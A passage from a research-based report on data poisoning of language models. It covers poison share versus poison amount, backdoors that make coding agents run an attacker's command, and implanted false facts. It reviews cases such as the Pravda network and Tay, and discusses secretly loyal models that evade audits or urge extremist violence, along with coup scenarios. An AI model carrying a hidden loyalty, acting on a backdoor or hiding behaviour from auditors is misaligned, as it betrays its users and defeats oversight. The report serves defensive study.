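In their preference experiments, Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same poison share meant more poisoned text for a larger model. Some pairs of models were therefore trained on nearly the same amount of poisoned text at very different shares, which allows a rough check of this argument.

| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Poison share | Shift after pretraining |
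|---|---|---|---|
| about 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| about 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| about 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| about 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

In each pair, the results were similar despite a tenfold difference in the poison's share of the training data. So even a preference without a trigger seems to have depended more on the amount of poison than on its share, contrary to the argument above. There are two likely reasons. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would hide the diluting effect of the extra clean text. Comparisons of these companies may also be so rare that the poison outweighed them in every dataset. The largest dataset had about 52 billion tokens, while commercial models train on trillions.

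Even if the amount of poisoned text is what matters, the attack needs a lot of it. The 11-point shift in the largest model took about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. By the survival estimate, an attacker would have to try to place comments on nearly 8 million pages for that many to survive, and instruction tuning mostly removed the effect. Organisations that publish their own sites don't depend on comments, and researchers have found propaganda sites that may work this way.

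Implanting a false fact also takes more than 250 documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that a model typically begins to accept an implanted fact after fine-tuning on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Implausible facts required more documents and more variety among them. When the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, keeping the total amount of training the same, one implausible fact's score on open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50%, while scores for plausible facts barely fell.

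An attacker who repeats one claim has an advantage over people who are simply wrong, because their mistakes tend to differ. Models trained on contradictory text usually prefer the correct answer, and *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) shows that this can happen without any built-in preference for truth. Suppose 50 documents give the right answer to a question and 50 give wrong answers, spread evenly over ten possibilities. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%, so it prefers the right answer. If all 50 wrong documents agreed, the two answers would be equally likely. The paper also suggests that errors a model can't predict are harder for it to learn, so training may do little to remove a coherent set of falsehoods.

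### When the share or the mixture matters

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, took up the question of complex behaviours. They planted a backdoor that makes a coding agent run an attacker's command, then trained the model into a working agent on clean data. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of test prompts. At 0.01% this fell to 0.8%, and at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%. (The researchers put the slight rise down to chance, since they trained only one model at each of the lower shares.)

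Here ten times as many poisoned documents had almost no effect, so the 250 that are enough for a gibberish backdoor aren't enough for every backdoor. But the result doesn't show whether the effect depends on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents. All these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the highest share also meant 200 times as many poisoned documents as the lowest.

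The form of the poison made a large difference. When the trigger was something that would occur naturally in the target's own work, documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose had a 92.7% success rate after all later training, compared with 3.2% for sample conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training replaces a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. In the experiments on car makers and vaccines, the preferences that faded had all been planted using questions with answers. Preferences planted using statements of fact might have lasted longer, but nobody has tested this.

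The success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Planted preferences, however, faded more in larger models, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

For accuracy-degrading poisoning, the usual measure is the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared clean and poisoned language models that had trained on the same number of tokens. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately followed a power law:

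Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where ε is the poison share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In a simple, smooth model of training, a would be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare but informative examples in the data. If the law holds as datasets grow, a fixed number of bad documents does less and less general harm, unlike the 250 documents that carry a backdoor.

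In fine-tuning, the hidden preferences of Phantom Transfer also depended on the share of poisoned data. But adding clean data doesn't always weaken an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all in reply to requests from a user with a certain first name. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A student trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean lists for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared, and never otherwise.

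This happens because clean examples show the student that German goes with the user's name, not with the number task. Let a be the weight the student gives to the task as a sign of German, and b the weight it gives to the name. The task and the name always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training on them requires only that a + b = 1, and the student can put most of the weight on the task. It is then less likely to answer in German when the named user asks about something else. The clean lists have the task without the name or any influence from German, so they require a = 0, which leaves b = 1.

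The effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the 30,000 lists were poisoned, and disappeared when all or none were. The attack also needed enough poisoned examples. In a related experiment with old-fashioned bird names, 600 poisoned examples among 20,000 clean ones made a model adopt a nineteenth-century persona in 77.3% of its answers to the named user. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total, it did so in 7.7%.

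A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the batch is combined with the rest of the data. The result applies to behaviour with a trigger. Clean lists didn't make the students answer everyone in German, so they don't help an attacker who wants a preference to appear everywhere.

### Errors beyond the planted fact

A planted falsehood can also affect answers that the attacker never intended to change. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, taught models false capitals for 11 countries, such as Berlin for France, and then had them play a guessing game. The board shows eight cities, and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is in a given group of four of them. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, so the pick can change only if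 the answers change. The control models received the same training, but with true statements.

The false data was added in further training of models that had already been pretrained, some of which were also instruction-tuned. Each false capital appeared in 1,000 added statements. In the runs with small Qwen models, the false statements made up about 35% of all tokens, 350 times the highest share in the experiments on company preferences.

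| Model | Accuracy after true statements | Accuracy after false statements | Rise in picks of the planted city (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 56.5% | 34.4% | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88.7% | 85.1% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 91.4% | 87.6% | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.7% | 79.2% | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.8% | 88.4% | 1.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.1% | 61.7% | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.4% | 96.1% | 2.4 |
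| Kimi-Linear-48B | 84.2% | 78.9% | 3.8 |

Accuracy fell in all eight models, by between 3.3 and 26.4 points. The smaller losses are within the typical variation between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain all of them because every model's accuracy fell. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time, so their direct answers greatly overstated how often they would act on that belief.

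In seven of the eight models, the drop in accuracy was larger than the rise in picks of the planted city, so the models also made other mistakes more often. This can happen when a model answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin, because a third city may then fit those answers as well as Paris or Berlin does.

Qwen3.5-9B's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell 4.39 points after training on false capitals, but it fell nearly as much after the same training with true capitals. The difference was only 0.31 points, which could be chance, so most of the loss can't be attributed to the poison.

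Training on the correct facts didn't always repair the model. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on data in which false capitals replaced the true ones, then trained it on the true ones. The model preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models given the same corrective training scored 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, corrected models still scored 82.7%. The web is more like this second case, since a planted claim rarely replaces everything else on a subject.

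The researchers also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts reported that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police said 183 people had faced legal action, of whom 24 were charged with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens, and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model asserted that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text.

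Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so searching the model's answers for the false number would have missed more than half of those that repeated the story. In a further test, passages with the correct number but the words "arrests for arson" still produced the false claim in 58.3% of answers, while passages with the wrong number but accurate legal wording never did.

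## Suspected cases outside the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers know who poisoned the data because they did it themselves, and they can compare the result with a clean model. Someone who investigates a commercial chatbot usually has neither advantage. To call an event model-targeted poisoning, they would have to show that:

1. someone tampered with data in order to give a model a particular behaviour,
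2. the tampered data entered the model's training, and
3. training on the data moved the model towards that behaviour.

None of the best-known suspected cases clearly meets all three conditions. A propagandist whose pages never reach the training data has only attempted an attack. A chatbot that repeats propaganda may have learned it from text that nobody aimed at a model.

### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the conversational style of a 19-year-old woman. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, the chatbot used people's replies to refine its conversational model. The BBC's *Tay* reports that it was soon posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, and that Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours.

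Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". PCWorld noted that Lee didn't say how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both repeated their phrases and learned them.

If Lee was right that users coordinated, the intent is fairly clear. If Tay also learned the phrases and then used them with other people, the case meets all three conditions. If Tay only echoed its input, users could get it to produce offensive posts, but its model would stay the same, so this would not be poisoning. Lee's explanation is consistent with both possibilities.

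### Training, search and stored memory

Most modern chatbots don't change their parameters during a conversation, but planted text can still influence their answers in two ways that involve no training.

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system finds documents that match the question, adds them to the prompt and asks the model to base its answer on them. If one of the documents is propaganda, the model may repeat a claim that was not in its training data.

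Some assistants also save notes about a user and add them to the prompt in later conversations. If an attacker plants a note that the user trusts a certain brand, the note could bias the assistant's advice for months, but only for that user and only until someone deletes it.

Developers can block a bad website from search as soon as they find it, but they can't remove a preference in the model's parameters by deleting a single entry. The preference also reaches every user, including those who have search turned off.

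### The Pravda network

The most prominent accusation of poisoning concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them; one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network's content was probably written for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

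The evidence of intent is circumstantial. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a round table there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by spreading Russian narratives, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. But the French agency Viginum, which exposed the network in 2024, says that a company in Russian-occupied Crimea called TigerWeb runs it, and doesn't mention Dougan in that role. The network also started in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it probably wasn't created to influence chatbots.

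NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each claim three times, using a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim.

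Those figures probably overstate what ordinary users would see, since a third of the requests were attempts to get misinformation. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious.

Some of the audit's examples suggest that chatbots found Pravda's articles through search, and the audit doesn't show that any model had trained on them. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its findings in March. A few weeks is too short to pretrain and release a model, so the chatbot must have found the article online. NewsGuard writes that the network infiltrates chatbots' "retrieved data", but also describes the flooding of training data as a danger.

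### The case for data voids

The main reply came from Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* A data void is a topic that reliable sources barely cover, so a search mostly finds unreliable ones. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the citation to support a false claim.

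The three questions about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, never led to a Pravda citation. All 34 citations came from narrower questions, some that NewsGuard had used and others that the researchers had modelled on specific Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

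That last argument is weak. A preference absorbed in training should also be strongest on obscure topics, because the poisoned documents have fewer clean ones to outweigh. Citations are also a poor measure of what a model learned in training, since it can repeat a claim without linking to anything. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited Pravda, so Pravda pages found by search don't obviously explain most of them. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the chatbots made things up.

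The evidence from timing is stronger. On 20 October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. By 2 November, when the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* appeared, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated its claims. The tools could easily have found the claims through search, but 13 days was too short for them to have come from pretraining.

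LLM grooming can also work through search. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) uses the term for attempts to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. Deliberately filling a data void attacks a chatbot's search results but doesn't poison its training. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda fills data voids on purpose, because it mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject.

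### Audits in 2026

Later audits used more questions and newer models, but their results still range from under 10% to about 70%.

| Audit | Answers | Subject of the questions | Repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | false claims spread by Pravda | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 416 | claims spread by Pravda | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | about 3,000 | claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation | 16.6% |
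| Global Disinformation Index (GDI), October 2026 | 256 | contested claims in data voids | about 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | nearly 90,000 | Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine | under 10% |

Most of this variation probably comes from the choice of questions and what each audit counted. Demos, a British think tank, took 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner Group. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 52% of answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was never part of the public ChatGPT.

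Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for planting false material for chatbots to find, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from search results. Despite its name, RAG poisoning doesn't change the model.

GDI, which studies online disinformation, deliberately looked for data voids. One question in its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russia's defence ministry had announced the capture in July, but GDI says it never happened. Mistral Large answered the question eight times, sometimes stating the capture as fact and sometimes saying it had found no evidence for it.

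In the same study, GDI blocked 191 suspect sites from Claude Sonnet 5's searches and compared 34 pairs of answers, with and without the block. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the block and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other websites may have carried the same claims, or the model may have relied on something it had learned, but 34 pairs are too few to show which.

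*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) tested five leading models with 6,000 questions. Less than 10% of the answers aligned with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda. More than half of the answers that did give the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it. Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they used too few questions.

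The nearest thing to an official finding comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited body in Latvia. In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states were cited in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of these citations were to Pravda, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

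The rate didn't rise before the election, which suggested to the researchers that the differences came mainly from how the assistants find sources, not from a coordinated campaign. Unlike in the data-void studies, hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a shortage of reliable pages can't fully explain these citations.

### Propaganda in the training data

None of these audits shows whether models were trained on Pravda's text. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, approached that question by searching the web archive Common Crawl. It found 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

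The pages are therefore available to developers, but most crawled pages fail a developer's filters, as the experiments with planted comments showed. Some developers also exclude Pravda on purpose. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the network and other domains under EU sanctions from the training data. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had done so.

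DFRLab then looked for signs that Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, had been trained on particular articles by giving it an article's opening sentence and letting it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model couldn't reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites.

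The RT article almost certainly entered the model's training data, and the model learned its wording. That isn't enough to show model-targeted poisoning. RT has millions of human readers, and there is no evidence that it wrote the article for language models. A base model that can recite an article from its first sentence also may not endorse the article's claim when asked about it. The same test reveals little about Pravda, because the network published most of its articles after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

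DFRLab says this much Pravda content will "almost certainly skew" models' future answers, and cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model. But those documents planted a backdoor, whereas models learn from pro-Kremlin text about Ukraine alongside a great deal of other writing about the war. DFRLab's warning is more plausible for obscure claims and for languages with less training data.

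### Campaigns to damage models

The intent is clearest in the case of Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes its website: "We want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The project asks website owners to link to poisoned data, which one member described as computer code containing logic errors and other bugs.

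This is accuracy-degrading poisoning, not model-targeted poisoning. By August 2026 it was one of several such efforts. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes them as a growing movement to make AI systems less useful.

No one has published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on a deployed model. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the faulty code their crawlers collected or how much their filters removed. The power law described earlier suggests that general damage depends on the share of poisoned data, so the campaign would need to contribute a lot of faulty code. Success would also be hard to recognise, because models write buggy code for many other reasons.

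### Why attribution is hard

Sadeddine and colleagues note that developers don't usually publish full details of their training data. An outsider therefore can't check whether a suspicious page was in it. A tester could at least rule out search results as the source of a false claim by turning off search and asking about claims that predate the end of the training data. But Pravda mostly copies material from elsewhere, so a model that had learned one of its false claims might have learned it from RT.

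A political lean can also arise without anyone attacking a model. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that models answer questions about governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, but they also found state-coordinated media in open training datasets and tested its influence in pretraining experiments. They call this "institutional influence". A government that controls its newspapers to influence its own citizens will also influence a model trained on those newspapers, even if its officials never considered AI.

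The direction of a model's bias is weak evidence of who caused it. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared openly available models that developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. When tested in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. Anyone inferring the developers' sympathies from these answers would have got them backwards. A bias can also come from what a chatbot looks up, as when Grok 4 consulted its owner's views before answering.

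The developer is in a much better position to find out. It could search its training data for Pravda pages, train two smaller models that differ only in whether their data includes those pages, and compare their answers with search turned off. A clear difference would show that the pages can change a model, although a larger model might respond differently. The comparison wouldn't show whether anyone had written the pages for that purpose.

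## Models secretly loyal to a particular actor

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argues that researchers have neglected the danger of a model that works for a particular actor without its users' knowledge. This actor, called the principal, could be a hostile government, the head of an AI company or anyone else powerful enough to arrange it. A developer has the best chance of discovering that someone poisoned its model, but the attacker may be one of its own executives.

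### What counts as a secret loyalty

The paper's abstract calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has told its operators, auditors or users. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the research organisation Forethought, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose. Without that condition, the definition could include a model that favours a government only because it learned from that government's newspapers.

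This category excludes open loyalties. If a company publishes rules that require its chatbot to promote the company's products, customers can object or switch to another chatbot. Kwon and colleagues think that public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation may be enough to deal with such cases.

The principal can also be an office. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives the example of the US presidency. A model loyal to the office would presumably serve each new president.

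Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider executives at leading AI companies the most likely to make a model secretly loyal, ahead of government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *AI Integrity* (2026), adds terrorists, whom it expects to have access only to public datasets, and AI systems that have developed their own goals. Poisoning data is one possible method, and *Secretly Loyal AIs* also mentions hiding clauses in a model's system prompt.

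### When the model acts and what it does

Kwon and colleagues describe loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is how widely a loyalty takes effect. At the narrow end, it takes effect only on a single trigger the attacker chose. At the broad end, the model constantly assesses whether it could help its principal. Action breadth is the range of things the model might then do, from one action fixed in advance to any action it judges useful.

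| Planted behaviour | When it appears | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed backdoor | when the input contains the trigger | one action chosen by the attacker |
| Brand preference | whenever someone asks about that kind of product | recommends the brand, in varying words |
| General loyalty | whenever the model sees a good opportunity | whatever would help the principal most, including nothing |

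A brand preference therefore activates fairly broadly but allows little choice of action. If an attacker makes a model prefer one company's phones, the model will recommend them to everyone, including a regulator testing it for bias. A model with a general loyalty to the company might instead recommend a rival's phone to the regulator, and later tone down a journalist's draft about the company's exploding batteries.

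*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that this second model would need to know who the principal is and what they want, because the attacker gives it a goal instead of a behaviour. It would also need to recognise opportunities, estimate the risk of getting caught and choose an action that fits the situation.

The definitions differ on whether simpler behaviour counts as a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues include loyalties with a narrow trigger and a fixed action. Davidson and colleagues exclude ordinary backdoors and count only systems that are "reliably and flexibly optimising" for their true controllers. Evidence that someone has built the first kind may therefore be of little use in judging the second.

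The labels can mislead too. Shamsi's *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* offers small research models that favour Coca-Cola or Pepsi, and labels some versions "broad" and "contextual". "Broad" here means that the preference appears by itself on relevant topics, so the models labelled this way still have a brand preference. The description of the models includes no measurements.

### What researchers have built

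In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models that encourage a user to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, if the user already holds extreme views and the act would benefit a particular politician. In other conversations, the models behave like normal assistants.

The loyalty appeared in about 70% of suitable test conversations at each of three model sizes (1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters). It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations with users who lacked the extreme views, and in at most 1% when the act would have benefited a different politician. Testers who questioned the models without knowing the principal's identity didn't find the loyalty.

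Training the model to be loyal took about 60,000 conversations, whereas a simple backdoor, in which a fixed trigger produces a fixed reply, worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. The comparison is inexact because many of the conversations taught the model when not to act.

The loyalty persisted when the poisoned data was diluted with clean data. Lamerton and Roger mixed in ordinary conversations until the poison share was between 3% and 12.5%, and the models still activated 56–65% of the time. They kept the amount of poison roughly constant, so this doesn't show that less poison would have been enough.

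The behaviour was also fragile, appearing in only 40–50% of conversations improvised by another AI model that knew both the principal and the conditions for activation. Before any of this training, the smallest model already gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of such conversations. Models trained on the diluted data almost never activated in improvised conversations.

*Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs* describes a later experiment that further trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using a second AI model as judge. A score for the variety of the model's actions rose from 0.54 to 0.81, and it began to attack the credibility of the principal's opponents, which it hadn't done before. But the training rewarded variety directly, so the result doesn't show that the model had worked out what would help its principal. The model still acted on its loyalty only in the same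 narrow situation.

The post reports that the extra training reduced how often the model acted for the wrong politician from about 26% to 8%. Lamerton and Roger had measured a rate of only 1% in the original model, so the improvement may depend on how the researchers tested it.

There is no sign so far of a model that decides for itself when and how to serve a hidden principal. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a page about a research training programme, still lists as an open question how broad a loyalty one can build into a model. In June 2026, IAPS judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for an attacker. Training on innocent-looking data that covertly carries a preference has made models name the United Kingdom as their favourite country, but nobody has used this method to make a model plan on the country's behalf.

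### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released the chatbot Grok 4. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering, behaviour that surprised some experts, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025).

The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this behavior on his first attempt (*Grok*, 2025). He asked Grok which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and asked for a one-word answer. Grok searched the web for Musk's position, searched Musk's posts on X and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of the arguments on both sides.

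Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which didn't mention Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked to Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion.

xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It wrote that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also told the model not to trust the web on questions about its own preferences, and Willison noted that it later had to strengthen that instruction.

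The Daily Herald reported another innocent explanation from the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who suggested that Grok may have treated "Who do you support?" as a question about xAI's position.

The case shows that a widely used model can defer to one powerful person even when its system prompt doesn't tell it to. Kwon and colleagues cite it as an example of a deployed model that "systematically" consulted one individual's views. "Systematically" is too strong, since the model didn't always look to Musk's views when asked the same question.

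Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's views don't show that anyone intended to make it loyal to him. A model could start consulting its owner's views because someone trained it to, or because it inferred that it should from facts about its maker, and the searches would look the same. Users could also read Grok's reasoning, which in one case included "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered", according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*. Someone who wanted the loyalty to be secret would be unlikely to leave that reasoning visible. xAI could settle the question with its training records, but when the searches were reported, it hadn't published even the technical description that companies usually release with a new model.

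### How a loyalty could lead to a coup

Davidson and colleagues worry about future AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. In one of their scenarios, the head of an AI company orders its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to that person. Those models then make their successors loyal in the same way. Eventually governments and armies deploy the loyal systems, and military robots that passed every security test carry out a coup.

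The argument is that a coup normally needs many people's cooperation. Soldiers often refuse to take part, and officials resign or talk to the press. AI systems could replace these people, and an entire AI workforce could run on a few compromised models. A plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army either, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

Automated AI research would also make the loyalty easier to plant, because fewer humans would be watching. Outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they audit, or might lack access to the training data.

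Davidson and colleagues accept that in 2025 it would have been very hard to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) says the danger starts when AI matches human experts in AI research, and recommends working on defences earlier so that they are ready in time.

### Why the plan might fail

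A plot to make a model secretly loyal to someone requires several difficult things to go right. The model has to learn the intended loyalty and not something similar. If an attacker tries to make it serve one dictator, it might become friendly to dictators in general, which people would notice. It has to hide the loyalty from developers who can read its reasoning and control whom it communicates with. It also has to keep the loyalty through later training. Planted preferences for companies mostly faded when researchers trained their models further. Finally, someone has to give the model a job in which it can do serious harm.

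Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that the first requirement may not be very hard to meet, since their models rarely acted for the wrong politician. But those models only had to recognise one kind of conversation.

Defenders also have an advantage against secret loyalties that they lack against accidental misalignment, in which a model develops harmful goals nobody intended. Ordinary training methods could cause accidental misalignment in every company's models, but a secret loyalty exists only where someone planted it, so another company's model probably doesn't share it. A government could give the same task to models from three companies and investigate if one repeatedly favours the same person. Davidson and colleagues likewise recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

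This check works only if the models are independent. Companies train on much of the same web text, so one poisoned source could reach several models, and some hidden preferences can pass between different model families. The check also fails if one company's model gets so far ahead that no other model can judge its work.

Another advantage is that there are only so many people and governments for whom anyone would take this risk. But checking even a short list can take many test conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 for each combination of principal and activation condition. That makes 500 conversations for 25 principals and one condition, or 50,000 if there are 100 possible conditions. A model with a general loyalty might still behave well in all of them.

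If a company catches the person who planted a loyalty, it can dismiss them and retrain the model, whereas accidental misalignment may return for the same reasons as before. Defenders may also find evidence of the attack in chat logs, because a person who uses AI to plant a loyalty has to tell the AI what to do. To influence its successors, a loyal model has to interfere with their training, so *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* recommends closely monitoring training data and other parts of model development.

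These are good reasons to be optimistic about stopping an outsider or a junior employee. They are much weaker when the attacker is the head of the company, the case Davidson and colleagues fear most, because that person may be able to delete the logs, choose the auditors and dismiss anyone who objects. Comparing the model with other companies' models is one of the few safeguards that the head of the company couldn't switch off.

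An insider may not need to poison data. Forethought points out that it could be easier to replace a deployed model with a loyal copy that no one has audited. Protecting the training data wouldn't prevent such a swap.

The worst scenarios therefore depend on abilities that no experiment has demonstrated and on failures of oversight inside a company, though simpler attacks need neither. IAPS considers planted political bias the least worrying form of subversion because standard tests detect it fairly easily, but that seems too confident for a bias confined to one topic, such as the bias researchers planted against Joe Biden.

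### What companies and governments have done

In a January 2026 note, Forethought guessed that leading AI companies audited their trained models but couldn't reliably prevent someone from replacing a deployed model with another. It treated a tamper-proof record of all training data as a further step that companies had yet to take.

Outside auditing has advanced a little. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google couldn't see the outside evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts could help against secret loyalties, since an insider who knows the tests can train a model to pass them.

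In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, which will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The requirement starts in 2028 and does not specifically address secret loyalties.

IAPS has proposed more specific measures to the US government. It wants intelligence agencies to test AI companies' security, and it wants private specialists to try to poison leading models. It also calls for NIST to issue voluntary security standards, for a centre where companies and security agencies can share information about threats, and for government research programmes on detecting subverted models.

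## Defences that act on the data and the training method

A developer can defend against poisoning before having a finished model to test, by changing either the training data or how the model learns from it. For image models alone, Cinà and colleagues sorted more than 70 defences into six families. The defences differ most in their assumptions. Some work only if poisoned examples look unusual, some only if there are few of them, and some only if wrong labels are random mistakes. An attacker who plants a preference can violate any of these assumptions.

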